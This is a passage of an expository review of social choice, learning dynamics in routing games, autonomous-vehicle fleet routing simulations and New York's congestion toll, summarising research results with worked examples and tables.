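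Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once. Roughly, the method must produce a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and not give one person all the power.

The residents can also vote strategically. If the Centre group sees what the mayor is doing, it can vote for the road in the first round, although it prefers buses. The road then beats refunds, and the group gets its second choice instead of its third. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if three or more options can win and chance plays no part, any voting rule either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

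There are several ways to avoid the problems the theorems describe. Koster and colleagues offered only two rules at a time and picked one at random, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the votes. Voting for the rule they liked less could only make it more likely to be picked, so nobody had a reason to vote dishonestly. Their tournament of rival rules, with simulated voters, also produced no circles. But somebody still had to decide which two rules people would see.

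Restricting the kind of disagreement also helps. Suppose people choose a point on a line, such as *η* in the orchard, and everyone prefers points closer to their own favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median favourite then beats every other point in a majority vote. If three voters want 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, and none of them can bring it closer to their own favourite by exaggerating. The orchard example uses the average instead, which is 0.6 here, but the first voter can pull it down to 0.5 by claiming to want 0.1. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their planner can get people to report honestly. Putting every goal on one line also means somebody has already ruled out goals that don't fit on it.

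Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train a planner may try to influence the rule it learns. For instance, a group of rich players could hold back coins during training so that the planner learns that they contribute only if it pays them more. The lottery in Koster's study gave people a reason to vote honestly, but it wouldn't stop players from distorting the training data in this way.

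### Discussion and explanation

Voting records people's preferences but gives them no chance to change each other's minds or propose something new. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that a planner trained on votes offers only a limited form of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or political leadership. Ostrom found that talk alone reduces overharvesting, which suggests that the lack of deliberation is a practical problem as well as a moral one.

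Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use language models to address part of this problem. Their example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could not choose a compromise because none was on the ballot. In their method, people describe their views in their own words. A language model drafts statements that might appeal to many of them and estimates how strongly each person would agree. The method then selects a small set of statements and assigns each to an equal share of the participants.

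With 100 people and five statements, the method guarantees that if any 20 or more people would all rate some other statement above a certain level, at least one of them has been assigned a statement that she rates that highly. The guarantee assumes that the language model judges people's views perfectly, so Fish and colleagues also tested the results. They drew five statements on abortion policy from the views of 100 US residents and showed them to another 100. Of these, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The method isn't limited to the options on a fixed ballot, but the participants don't discuss anything with each other, and the decision still has to be made after the method produces five opposing statements.

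People may also find it hard to accept a rule that nobody can explain to them. Koster and colleagues gave their planner no memory of earlier rounds, which allowed them to draw its rule as a simple chart. Surprisingly, participants rated the rule as more transparent and predictable than equal sharing, though they had learned both rules only by playing. They also didn't know whether a person or a program was dividing the fund, and might have voted differently if they had. However, a planner without memory cannot reward someone for a long record of contributing. Balaguer and colleagues also used a network without memory, and say they could not have analysed its rule this way otherwise.

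## Do learning agents settle where the rules point?

A designer usually predicts what agents will do under a set of rules by computing an equilibrium, but this does not show whether learning agents will ever reach it. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies drivers who repeatedly choose between two roads. There is a single equilibrium, which is also the best possible traffic pattern, but drivers who react too strongly to each day's travel times never settle into it.

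### A learning rule for two roads

Suppose road 1 takes 30*x* minutes when a share *x* of the drivers use it, and road 2 takes 70(1 − *x*) minutes. Both take 21 minutes when *x* is 0.7, so the equilibrium share *b* is 0.7. No other split gives a lower average travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1.

The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule in machine learning and game theory. After each trip, a driver multiplies the probability of choosing each road by a factor that is smaller the longer that road took, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a road took *c* minutes, the factor is exp(−*λc*), where *λ* is the learning speed. With a *λ* of 0.05, if one road was a minute faster than the other, the odds of choosing it the next day rise by about 5%.

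In a very large crowd of identical drivers, the probability of choosing road 1 is also the share of drivers on it. Tomorrow's odds are therefore

*x*′/(1 − *x*′) = *x*/(1 − *x*) · exp(−*λ*[30*x* − 70(1 − *x*)]).

The square bracket equals 100(*x* − 0.7). Writing *a* for 100*λ* and solving for tomorrow's share gives

*x*′ = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) exp(*a*(*x* − *b*))).

The number *a* measures how strongly the drivers as a group react when the split is wrong. It rises with the learning speed and the size of the costs. It also rises with the number of drivers, because in this model each extra driver adds to the delay.

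If the share on road 1 is too high by a small amount *d*, the next day's correction is about *ab*(1 − *b*)*d*. When *ab*(1 − *b*) is between 1 and 2, the drivers overshoot, but by less each day. When it is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the error it was meant to correct. The equilibrium is therefore stable only if

*a* < 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)),

which is about 9.5 for a *b* of 0.7.

If 60% of the drivers start on road 1, it takes 18 minutes and road 2 takes 28. When *a* is 5, the share on road 1 rises to 71% and then settles at 70%. When *a* is 15, the same ten-minute difference sends far too many drivers to road 1.

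| Day | Share on road 1 | Time on road 1 | Time on road 2 | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 26.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 10.3 | 46.0 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 29.7 | 0.6 | 29.5 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 17.6 | 29.0 | 22.3 |
| Average of days 1–4 | 0.70 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 27.4 |

*Times in minutes, for* a *= 15.*

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on *b*. If the two roads are identical, *b* is one half and the threshold is 8. Above it, traffic falls into a two-day cycle from almost every starting point. As *a* grows, nearly everyone takes the same road one day and the other the next, and the average journey approaches twice its shortest possible length.

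Chotibut and colleagues prove that if the roads differ, a large enough *a* always leads to chaos. Under the definition they use, from Li and Yorke, this means that uncountably many starting points have paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate again. There are also cycles of every length. A forecaster who measured today's traffic slightly wrong might then be unable to predict which road will be jammed in a month, even though the rule contains no randomness.

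### Good average shares, bad average journeys

The share on road 1 in the table averages 0.70 over the four days, which is the equilibrium share. Chotibut and colleagues prove that this holds in the long run for every *a* and every starting point other than 0 and 1. Each day, the logarithm of the odds changes by −*a*(*x* − *b*). Adding up the changes over *T* days gives

sum of (*x* − *b*) = (log-odds on the first day − log-odds after *T* days)/*a*.

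The share always stays some distance away from 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is bounded. Dividing by *T* shows that the average share approaches *b*.

This is a partial defence of equilibrium predictions, since a designer who only needs the average load on each road, perhaps to plan repairs, can still use them. But travel times don't average out in the same way, because a road is slow on the days when most drivers are on it. In the table, each road takes about 21 minutes on average, while the average driver takes 27.4. Chotibut and colleagues give the exact relation for roads like these:

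average journey / best possible average = 1 + (variance of *x*)/(*b*(1 − *b*)).

The variance is the average squared distance of *x* from *b*. It is 0.064 over the four days, which makes journeys 30% longer than necessary.

A driver who always took the same road, whichever it was, would save about 6 minutes a day. The drivers in the table are therefore not no-regret learners, and the 4/3 limit that Garrido-Merchán extends to such learners does not apply to them. Drivers might also notice the saving. If just over a third of them ignored the daily news and kept to a fixed 70–30 split, the formula implies that the equilibrium would be stable again for the rest, because fewer drivers would react to each imbalance.

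### How stronger incentives can unsettle traffic

Tolls can stop drivers from settling. This is a deduction from Chotibut and colleagues' formula for the stability threshold, not one of their theorems. When a road's travel time is purely proportional to its traffic, the delay a driver causes to others equals her own travel time. A toll adjusted each day to match that delay therefore doubles the combined cost of time and toll on both roads, to 60*x* and 140(1 − *x*) in the example. The equilibrium share is still 0.7, but *a* doubles, so drivers with an *a* of 5, who would have settled within two days, now have an *a* of 10 and no longer settle.

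The toll was pointless in that example because the equilibrium was already the best split. A toll is needed in Pigou's example, where road A takes 60 minutes and road B takes 60*x*. The fixed toll of 30 on B and a variable toll of 60*x* both move the equilibrium to an even split. But the gap between the two roads' costs is 60(*x* − ½) under the fixed toll and 120(*x* − ½) under the variable one. If *λ* is 0.1, *a* is 6 under the fixed toll, which is below the threshold of 8, so the drivers settle. Under the variable toll *a* is 12, which is above the threshold, and the share on B ends up alternating between about 7% and 93%. The average journey then takes 56 minutes, so the swings lose about three quarters of the 15 minutes that the toll should have saved.

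A fixed toll changes *b* but not *a*, and it can still affect stability. With the roads that take 30*x* and 70(1 − *x*), a fixed toll of 10 minutes on road 1 lowers *b* from 0.7 to 0.6, which lowers the threshold from 9.5 to 8.3. Drivers whose *a* is 9 would therefore settle without the toll but not with it. In general, the threshold is lower when the equilibrium is closer to an even split.

The designer therefore faces a trade-off. A fixed toll keeps drivers' reactions weaker, but to set it the designer has to know how many people will drive. A toll that follows the traffic corrects itself when demand changes, but it makes drivers react more strongly. Difference rewards can also make reactions stronger if all the vehicles learn at once. In the ten-vehicle example, each extra vehicle on B added 6 minutes to the travel time there but 12 to the charge.

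The problem is worse when delays rise steeply with traffic. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies two identical roads on which travel time is proportional to the *p*-th power of the traffic. If each road takes *C* minutes at an even split, the paper's stability condition amounts to a learning speed *a* below 2/(*pC*). For 30-minute journeys, this means that if one road was a minute faster, the odds of choosing it may rise by at most about 7% when *p* is 1, and by less than 2% when *p* is 4. As *a* grows without limit, the average travel time approaches 2^*p* times the best possible, because each day everyone crowds onto one road. When *p* is 4, that is 16 times the best possible, even though the equilibrium itself is optimal.

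### Slowing the learners down

Slower learning restores stability. In the linear case, drivers reach the equilibrium fastest when *a* is half the threshold. That is 4.8 when *b* is 0.7, which is why an *a* of 5 worked so well. Piliouras and colleagues object that the right speed depends on the total number of drivers and on how delays grow with traffic, and a single driver knows neither. If the number of drivers doubles, the highest safe learning speed halves.

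A designer who writes the agents' programs could set their learning rate, as long as demand is predictable. Agents could also start fast and learn ever more slowly, as no-regret learners commonly do. But *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) points out that an agent whose learning rate approaches zero stops learning from new observations. Such an agent would be slow to notice a new bridge or a closed lane.

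Chotibut and colleagues add that the guarantees for slowing learners can take too long to become useful. The standard bound on average regret is proportional to the largest loss an agent could face, which for drivers is the journey time if the whole city used one road. They estimate that the bound would take something like hundreds of years to become useful for New York. This reflects the weakness of the bound more than how long drivers take to settle. In the two-road example, where the worst journey is 70 minutes, the bound guarantees average regret below a minute only after about 3,500 days. But drivers who learned at the speed it prescribes for that period would have an *a* of about 1.7 and would settle within two weeks.

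Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that growing traffic can cancel the effect of a falling learning rate. If that rate falls like 1/√*n* after *n* days, the system stays chaotic forever as long as the number of drivers grows like √*n*.

### Other learning rules and mixed crowds

These results matter more because they hold for more than one learning rule. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends them to a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. An agent following such a rule picks the mix of actions that would have given the lowest total travel time so far, after adding a penalty for lopsided mixes. For a broad class of penalties, enough drivers always destabilise the equilibrium and cause chaos unless the roads are identical, but the average share still converges to *b*.

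They also found games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist. Drivers who start close enough to the equilibrium return to it, while others on the same roads never do. A designer who tests a toll by nudging traffic away from the equilibrium would see it recover and could wrongly conclude that the toll is safe. Piliouras and colleagues found chaos in simulations of a rule outside this family, in which the share of drivers on a road falls in proportion to how much more that road costs than the other.

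Real crowds also contain both fast and slow learners. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves that this mix isn't enough to smooth out the swings. If everyone learns slowly, the crowd settles, though who ends up on which road depends on their starting habits. If the roads differ and every type of driver learns fast enough, traffic becomes chaotic. One simulation with 999 types of driver, with different learning speeds and starting habits, was still chaotic after 20,000 rounds. The average journey was longer than at equilibrium whenever traffic failed to settle, although in some simulations it was shorter under chaos than under a regular cycle.

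Some learning rules do converge. Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, analyse a different adaptive rule for two players on two routes and show that its averaged motion approaches a resting point from almost every start. The averaged motion describes learning in very small steps, so this result fits the finding that slow learners settle. But outside traffic, learning can be less stable. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, study games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and find that the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. However, designers do not choose payoffs at random, and traffic games are among those in which learning settles most readily.

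A designer who relies on computed equilibria can also be too pessimistic about a rule. Piliouras and colleagues show that some of the bad equilibria behind worst-case bounds on the price of anarchy are unstable. Agents that learn gradually would move away from them, so a rule may do better in practice than it does at its worst equilibrium.

### Controlling the swings

Recent papers on this model focus more on describing the instability than on how to control it. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) uses the same two-road rule and describes chaotic play by its long-run statistics instead of by an equilibrium. A road authority could use such statistics to estimate how often to expect a jam, though not on which day. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) studies instabilities in a version of the model with risk-sensitive agents.

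Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) report in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* that memory loss can prevent chaos. Preventing chaos need not restore the equilibrium, however. In the extreme case, drivers remember only yesterday, and the busier road 1 was then, the fewer of them take it today. This rule cannot produce chaos, but the crowd can still switch roads every day.

A designer can avoid the problem with payments that make one action best for an agent whatever the others do, as in the steering schemes for games with a single simultaneous choice. On the roads that take 30*x* and 70(1 − *x*) minutes, the designer could assign 70% of the drivers to road 1 and charge them slightly more than 30 minutes' worth for using road 2. Road 1 is never more than 30 minutes slower, so it is always the better choice for them. The remaining drivers would be charged slightly more than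 70 minutes' worth for using road 1. Each driver's odds of taking the assigned road then rise every day, and faster learning only gets everyone to the right split sooner, after which nobody pays.

This works because the charges differ between drivers. An ordinary toll is the same for everyone, and if it made road 1 the better choice whatever the others did, every driver would take road 1. The designer must therefore know the right split in advance and have the power to assign drivers to roads.

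### Whether people learn this way

The theory predicts instability only if people react strongly enough, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments in which people's learning rates were much larger than the standard regret guarantees allow. These rates come from fitting a broader learning model that includes multiplicative weights as a special case. But a crowd that learns this fast may still be below the stability threshold.

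In laboratory route-choice games, people have often settled. *Route vs. Segment* reports an experiment in which large groups chose routes through a complicated network. Some participants committed to a whole route at the start, while others chose one segment at a time with full information about traffic. Both kinds of group converged rapidly to the equilibrium. A model combining regret avoidance with inertia, a tendency to repeat the previous choice, explained their behaviour. Inertia reduces the number of people who react at once, as did the drivers who ignored the daily news in the earlier calculation.

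In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, an experiment by Charles Noussair and Liang Qiao, giving everyone information about congestion made traffic less efficient early on, but in the long run it led to better results than giving it to nobody. Models in which people judge a road from a small sample of past trips captured much of the behaviour, including how people switched between routes. In their *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025), Noussair and Qiao compare these models with a version of the broader learning model. In *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour in Congestion Games* (2004), Chmura and Pitz also found simple reinforcement inadequate and had to extend it to match people's choices in games where the less crowded option wins.

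Computer programs may behave more like the drivers in the theory. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Devices using multiplicative weights or a related rule failed to settle and did worse than devices using a naive greedy rule.

Rapid convergence in a laboratory is consistent with the theory, which predicts it whenever *a* is below the threshold. A direct test would keep the roads the same and increase the number of drivers or the cost of delay, to see whether traffic that had settled starts to swing.

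## Does it work in traffic?

Traffic is a good place to test these views because the aim, shorter journeys, is easy to measure. Most of the evidence on learning vehicles comes from simulations in which software chooses routes for some of the drivers. The evidence on payments comes from real cities that charge people to drive.

### Ten vehicles that learn at once

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 cars that make the same trip every day by one of two routes. Cars on the shorter route have to give way to cars on the longer one. If everyone takes the shorter route, nobody has to wait and the trip averages 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the longer route, the trip averages 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switched alone would have to wait for all the others to pass, so both patterns are equilibria.

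After 200 days with only simulated human drivers, Psarou and colleagues replaced some of them with vehicles that learned by reinforcement, each rewarded for keeping its own trip short. A single learning vehicle quickly found the best route with every algorithm they tried. Ten vehicles learning at once did much worse. The table shows average trips after about 8,000 days of training. The training started from the better equilibrium, and the other twelve drivers kept to their routes.

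| Learning algorithm | Learning vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | – | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| Five others | 67.9 to 72.1 | 66.2 to 71.5 | 67.0 to 71.8 |

*Seconds per trip.*

MAPPO and IPPO, two variants of one popular method, settled on the shorter route after about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years of daily trips. With the other five algorithms, the vehicles were still choosing routes almost at random at the end. Yet ten vehicles with two routes each have only 1,024 possible combinations of routes. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as three to five learning vehicles.

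Learning is difficult because each vehicle's trips depend on which routes the others are trying. While some vehicles are still testing the longer route, those on the shorter one have to wait for them, so the shorter route looks worse than it would be if everyone used it. The human drivers have to wait too. Over the whole experiment, the average human driver lost about 12 hours with the two better algorithms and 33 to 36 hours with the others, on trips that would otherwise have taken about 120 hours in total.

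When Psarou and colleagues gave each human driver a 10% chance of switching routes, trips averaged 70 to 72 seconds even with the two better algorithms, longer than at either equilibrium. Training the vehicles centrally sped up learning in some cases, but it requires passengers to share their destinations. When the centrally trained vehicles started from the better equilibrium, trips still averaged 75.2 seconds for everyone.

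A company could avoid these problems by training its vehicles in a simulator, but Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator is good enough yet. Real people change their departure times, skip days and choose routes unpredictably, and a real network can have as many as 10⁴⁰ possible routes. Some of the training would therefore have to happen on real streets, where failed experiments delay people.

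This is a strong argument against letting many vehicles learn from scratch in a city, but a weaker one against automated routing in general. The ten vehicles replaced drivers who were already on the best route, so a fleet that copied those drivers would have had nothing to learn. But larger tests suggest that the difficulty is not limited to two roads. *URB* (2025), a benchmark with 29 real road networks, compares four learning algorithms with three simpler methods and finds that current learning methods "struggle to scale".

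### Six rewards in one town

Fleets can also learn successfully and leave other drivers worse off. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, with three routes for each of four combinations of start and destination. The drivers first learned for 1,000 days. Then autonomous vehicles replaced 377 of them. These vehicles used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the reward from each action. The fleet learned alone for 3,000 days, and then the fleet and the remaining drivers learned together for another 2,000.

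Akman and colleagues repeated this with six different rewards for the fleet. Each reward was based on some mix of a vehicle's own travel time, the fleet's average, the humans' average and everyone's average.

| The fleet's reward favours | Fleet | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own short trip ("selfish") | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Own and fleet's short trips ("collaborative") | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
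| Own short trip and everyone's ("social") | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Own short trip and long trips for humans ("competitive") | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Everyone's short trips ("altruistic") | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Long trips for humans ("malicious") | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

*Change in average travel time compared with human drivers only; averages of three runs.*

The first four rewards produced nearly the same result. The fleet moved onto the best routes, some human drivers moved off them, and the town's average journey became about 1% shorter. Part of the fleet's advantage may arise because the simulated human drivers choose partly at random, so they sometimes take a route they expect to be slower.

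The altruistic fleet was meant to shorten everyone's average journey but made it 7% longer. Each vehicle's reward depended on the average trip of all drivers who set out within five minutes of it, so its own choice had little effect on its reward. This is the noise problem of shared scores described earlier, and it probably also explains why the social reward worked much like the selfish one.

The malicious fleet slowed the human drivers by 5.4%, but its own trips became 36.3% longer, so few companies would want to copy it. Malicious vehicles did better in *RouteRL*, a later paper that introduces a simulator. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) turned 40 of 100 drivers in part of Cologne into malicious vehicles. These vehicles lengthened the humans' trips and still arrived faster themselves. In a Manhattan test with other rewards, the fleet's vehicles had shorter trips than the humans under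 every reward, but their lead shrank when their share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%.

### Charging vehicles for the delay they cause

The difference reward should fix the altruistic fleet's problem, because it isolates the effect of a single vehicle. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested it on the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. Each vehicle in the fleet received

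−(own travel time) − *β* × (delay caused to all others).

To measure the delay, the program reran each day without that vehicle and compared everyone else's travel times. The vehicle is selfish when *β* is 0, and its reward is exactly the difference reward when *β* is 1.

When a selfish fleet made up 40% of Ingolstadt's traffic, its trips became 3.7% shorter than before the switch and the humans' trips became 1.7% longer. With a *β* of 0.1, the humans' loss fell to 1.1%, and the gain for all traffic rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. Psarou and colleagues report that the fleet also gained from behaving socially, consistently across cities and runs. In this case, however, the fleet's improvement only rose from 3.74% to 3.79%, far less than the spread of about 0.7 points between runs.

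Putting more weight on others did not bring the total closer to the optimum, as it should have. Raising *β* to 0.2 improved the humans' result by only another 0.1 points and worsened the fleet's by 1.3, so traffic as a whole did no better than with a selfish fleet. In Provins, the full difference reward also led to longer journeys than a smaller weight did, both for the fleet and overall. Selfish drivers' reactions caused the problem in the earlier example with road permits, but they can't be the cause here because the humans in this simulation no longer changed their habits. Noise is one possible reason, since removing one car can change who has to stop at many junctions, and the measured delay may therefore include effects that the car could not learn to control. The fleet's vehicles may also have avoided the same roads at the same time.

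The calculation also takes a lot of computing, about 4.1 million extra simulations for 414 vehicles over 10,000 days of training. Charging only the 40% of vehicles whose choices mattered most reduced this to about 2.5 million, including the runs needed to identify those vehicles, and kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

When only the most influential tenth of the fleet counted the delay it caused, its trips became 0.2% longer than before the switch, while trips for the rest of the fleet became 4.2% shorter. As in the earlier ten-vehicle example, a person who owned just one of the influential cars would want the selfish version.

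### Fast and slow learners

In the Ingolstadt and Provins simulations, the fleet kept learning after the humans had stopped. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, study a milder imbalance, in which everyone learns but some learn faster. They cite evidence that wealthier people explore their cities more and tolerate more risk, and suggest that these people also adapt faster when a city opens a new road or railway.

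The first test uses a version of Braess's network with two starting points and 100 travellers at each. If both groups learn equally fast, neither has a lasting advantage after the new link opens. If one group learns faster, by up to five times, it ends up with shorter journeys, and the gap grows with the difference in learning speed. The system's average inefficiency is about the same either way, so a planner who looked only at total travel time would miss the inequality.

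The second test is a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro. Passengers travel from the west and the east to the central station, and crowding raises the cost of their trips. At equilibrium, both extensions to the network, the North–South line that opened in 2018 and a possible future link, lower travel costs and make them fairer. The gap in cost between west and east falls from 27 units to about 14 with the North–South line and to about 5 with the future link.

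Learning passengers do not always reach the equilibrium. After the North–South line opens in the model, if passengers from the east learn faster than those from the west, the western passengers end up at a larger disadvantage than they would at equilibrium. With the future link, some differences in learning speed prevent passengers from reaching the equilibrium. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that planners open new lines in stages or give better information to groups that learn more slowly.

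However, the link to wealth is weak. The cited evidence is about how much people explore, while the simulated groups explore equally and differ in how strongly they react to each trip. Data on actual travel would be needed to show whether richer commuters learn faster in this sense.

### One car on a Nashville motorway

Field tests of designed vehicles have so far focused more on how cars drive than on which routes they take. On a crowded motorway, a driver who brakes makes the driver behind brake too, and this can grow into a stop-and-go wave that moves back through the traffic. The delay each driver's braking causes for the people behind is an externality. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave.

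*Control of multi-agent systems*, a 2023 survey, describes an early test in which one automated car drove with 20 others on a ring road. The survey reports that the automated car reduced fuel use by 43% and hard braking by 98%. But no other cars can join a closed ring and fill the gap that a steady driver leaves.

In 2022, researchers put 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in what was then the largest experiment of its kind on an open motorway. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analyse one of these vehicles in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, using data from roadside cameras that tracked all the traffic around it. They found that this single car, in one of four lanes, reduced the swings in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles.

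This is evidence that a designer who controls a few vehicles can change how others drive. But it concerns only one car and doesn't establish how much time or fuel the hundred vehicles saved together. The car also followed a fixed control rule that engineers had written instead of learning from rewards, which avoids the long and disruptive training that Psarou and colleagues warn about.

### New York's nine-dollar toll

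Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged a $9 toll for most cars entering Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times (5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends). Car drivers pay once a day, and 75% less at night. The toll for trucks and buses is $14.40 to $21.60. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's public transport, collects the money. The toll stayed in force through its first year despite several federal orders to end it.

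The MTA counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in that year, a drop of 11%, or about 73,000 a day. Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing* (2026) reports more than $550 million in revenue. *NYC taxis and buses pick up speed with congestion pricing toll*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the MTA expected $548.3 million for 2025 after costs.

These figures come from the body that collects the toll and spends the revenue. Vehicle counts also don't show how fast the remaining vehicles move, and estimates of speed vary widely. amNewYork's *Congestion pricing* reports the figures that the state and the MTA published. The Regional Plan Association, a non-profit, worked with researchers at Hunter College on separate figures for taxis and buses. The table compares these with an estimate from *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh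 and colleagues, 2026).

| Measured by | What | Compared with | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and MTA | Cars in the zone, weekdays | Before the toll | +4% |
| State and MTA | Buses | Before the toll | +2.3% |
| State and MTA | Crossings into Manhattan | Before the toll | +23% |
| Regional Plan Association | Taxi trips starting or ending in the zone | Same months of 2024 | +1.4% |
| Regional Plan Association | Buses in the zone | Before the toll | +3% |
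| Cook and colleagues | Traffic in the zone | Estimate of speeds without the toll | +11% |

The results differ partly because traffic conditions varied from place to place. Queues at bridges and tunnels shrank a great deal, while taxis in Midtown still averaged only 11.7 kilometres an hour. The results also rely on different comparisons. Average taxi speeds had been falling since 2021, so if they would have kept falling without the toll, a comparison with 2024 understates its effect.

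Cook and colleagues deal with this by using Google Maps data from other large American cities, which had no such toll. They combine those cities into a "synthetic" New York whose traffic followed the real city's before January 2025, and treat the difference after that as the effect of the toll. Several of them work for Google, but none of the speed data comes from the MTA. The comparison matters because traffic usually moves faster in January and February. In their first draft, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), average speeds in the zone at peak times on weekdays rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour, or 18%. Allowing for the seasonal change reduced the estimate to 15%, and the later version, which replaces the draft, puts it at 11%.

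Comparing the zone with nearby streets would be simpler but riskier. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) points out that the toll affects nearly everyone who travels in New York, so no part of the city makes a clean comparison group. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) uses untolled parts of the city as its comparison group. If the toll also reduces traffic there, the comparison understates the toll's effect.

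*Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) compares ambulance response times on either side of the toll zone's boundary. It uses this design because the fire department began sending patients to the nearest hospital at about the same time as the toll began, which distorts simpler comparisons. The study finds little sign that the toll pushed the problem into neighbouring areas. Gioino (2026), in *New York's congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times*, reports that the toll cut response times by a minute. Streetsblog NYC (2026) quotes the study's estimate that about 21% fewer passenger vehicles and 18% fewer trucks drove near the boundary.

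Using their comparison cities, Cook and colleagues find that the toll had little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of people on foot. These results give little support to state officials, who had credited the toll with a 22% drop in air pollution and a 6.3% rise in sales tax revenue, or to opponents, who had predicted damage to businesses.

The speed gain may change over time. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), a data-blog article, reports that fewer vehicles were entering the zone than in the first year, but that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds had fallen. The state's own before-and-after speed figures, however, had risen. Fewer vehicles entering the zone may not make its streets faster if those inside drive around for longer or lose road space to bus and bicycle lanes.

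### Who gained and who paid

In the two-road example at the start, drivers gained nothing from the toll unless they got the money back. New York's drivers did better because most of them never pay the city's toll. Many trips outside the tolled zone use roads that lead to it, and traffic on those roads sped up too. Cook and colleagues find that each of these untolled trips gains only a little, but there are so many that together they account for most of the total benefit to drivers.

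Removing a few cars helps most on roads that were close to jamming. In the first draft's data for January and February 2025, traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over 5 miles an hour more on the bridge. Gains were similar in rich and poor neighbourhoods and larger near the zone. In the Bronx, average speeds fell by 2.5%, although trips from there to the zone became faster.

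The toll also varies by type of road user. A private driver pays $9 a day, a taxi passenger $0.75 a trip, and a ride-hailing passenger $1.50 a trip. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, argue that this is unfair and limits what the toll can achieve, because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. A driver who enters the zone and parks all day pays six times as much as a passenger whose ride-hailing trip may add just as much to the traffic.

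The third camp would ask whether the people affected accept the toll. In December 2024, 29% of New York residents supported it. Cook and colleagues' first draft compares this with Stockholm, where support for a similar charge rose from 36% before it began to 66% a year later. This suggests people judge a rule differently once they have lived under it. The participants who voted on rules for the common fund had also lived under them first.

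### From separate drivers to rival fleets

New York's toll is crude because it is the same at eight in the morning as at eight in the evening, however bad the traffic is and however far a car drives inside the zone. Drivers knew the price in advance, and enough of them changed their plans to speed up the streets, though nobody changed their goals or told them which way to go. This is better evidence for steering with payments than any of the simulations, because the agents were real people whose learning rules nobody knew.

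However, it is evidence about people who mostly decide for one car at a time. A firm that owns many cars already takes into account the delay they cause each other, so the same toll affects the firm differently. Suppose two rival firms each own five of the ten vehicles on roads A and B, and each firm minimises its own vehicles' combined travel time and tolls.

| Toll on road B | Ten separate drivers: number on B | Total travel time | Two firms: number on B | Total travel time |
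|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | up to 10 | up to 600 | 6 or 7 | 456 or 474 |
| 15 | 7 | 474 | 5 | 450 |
| 29 | 5 | 450 | 4 | 456 |

*Tolls in minutes, total times in vehicle-minutes.*

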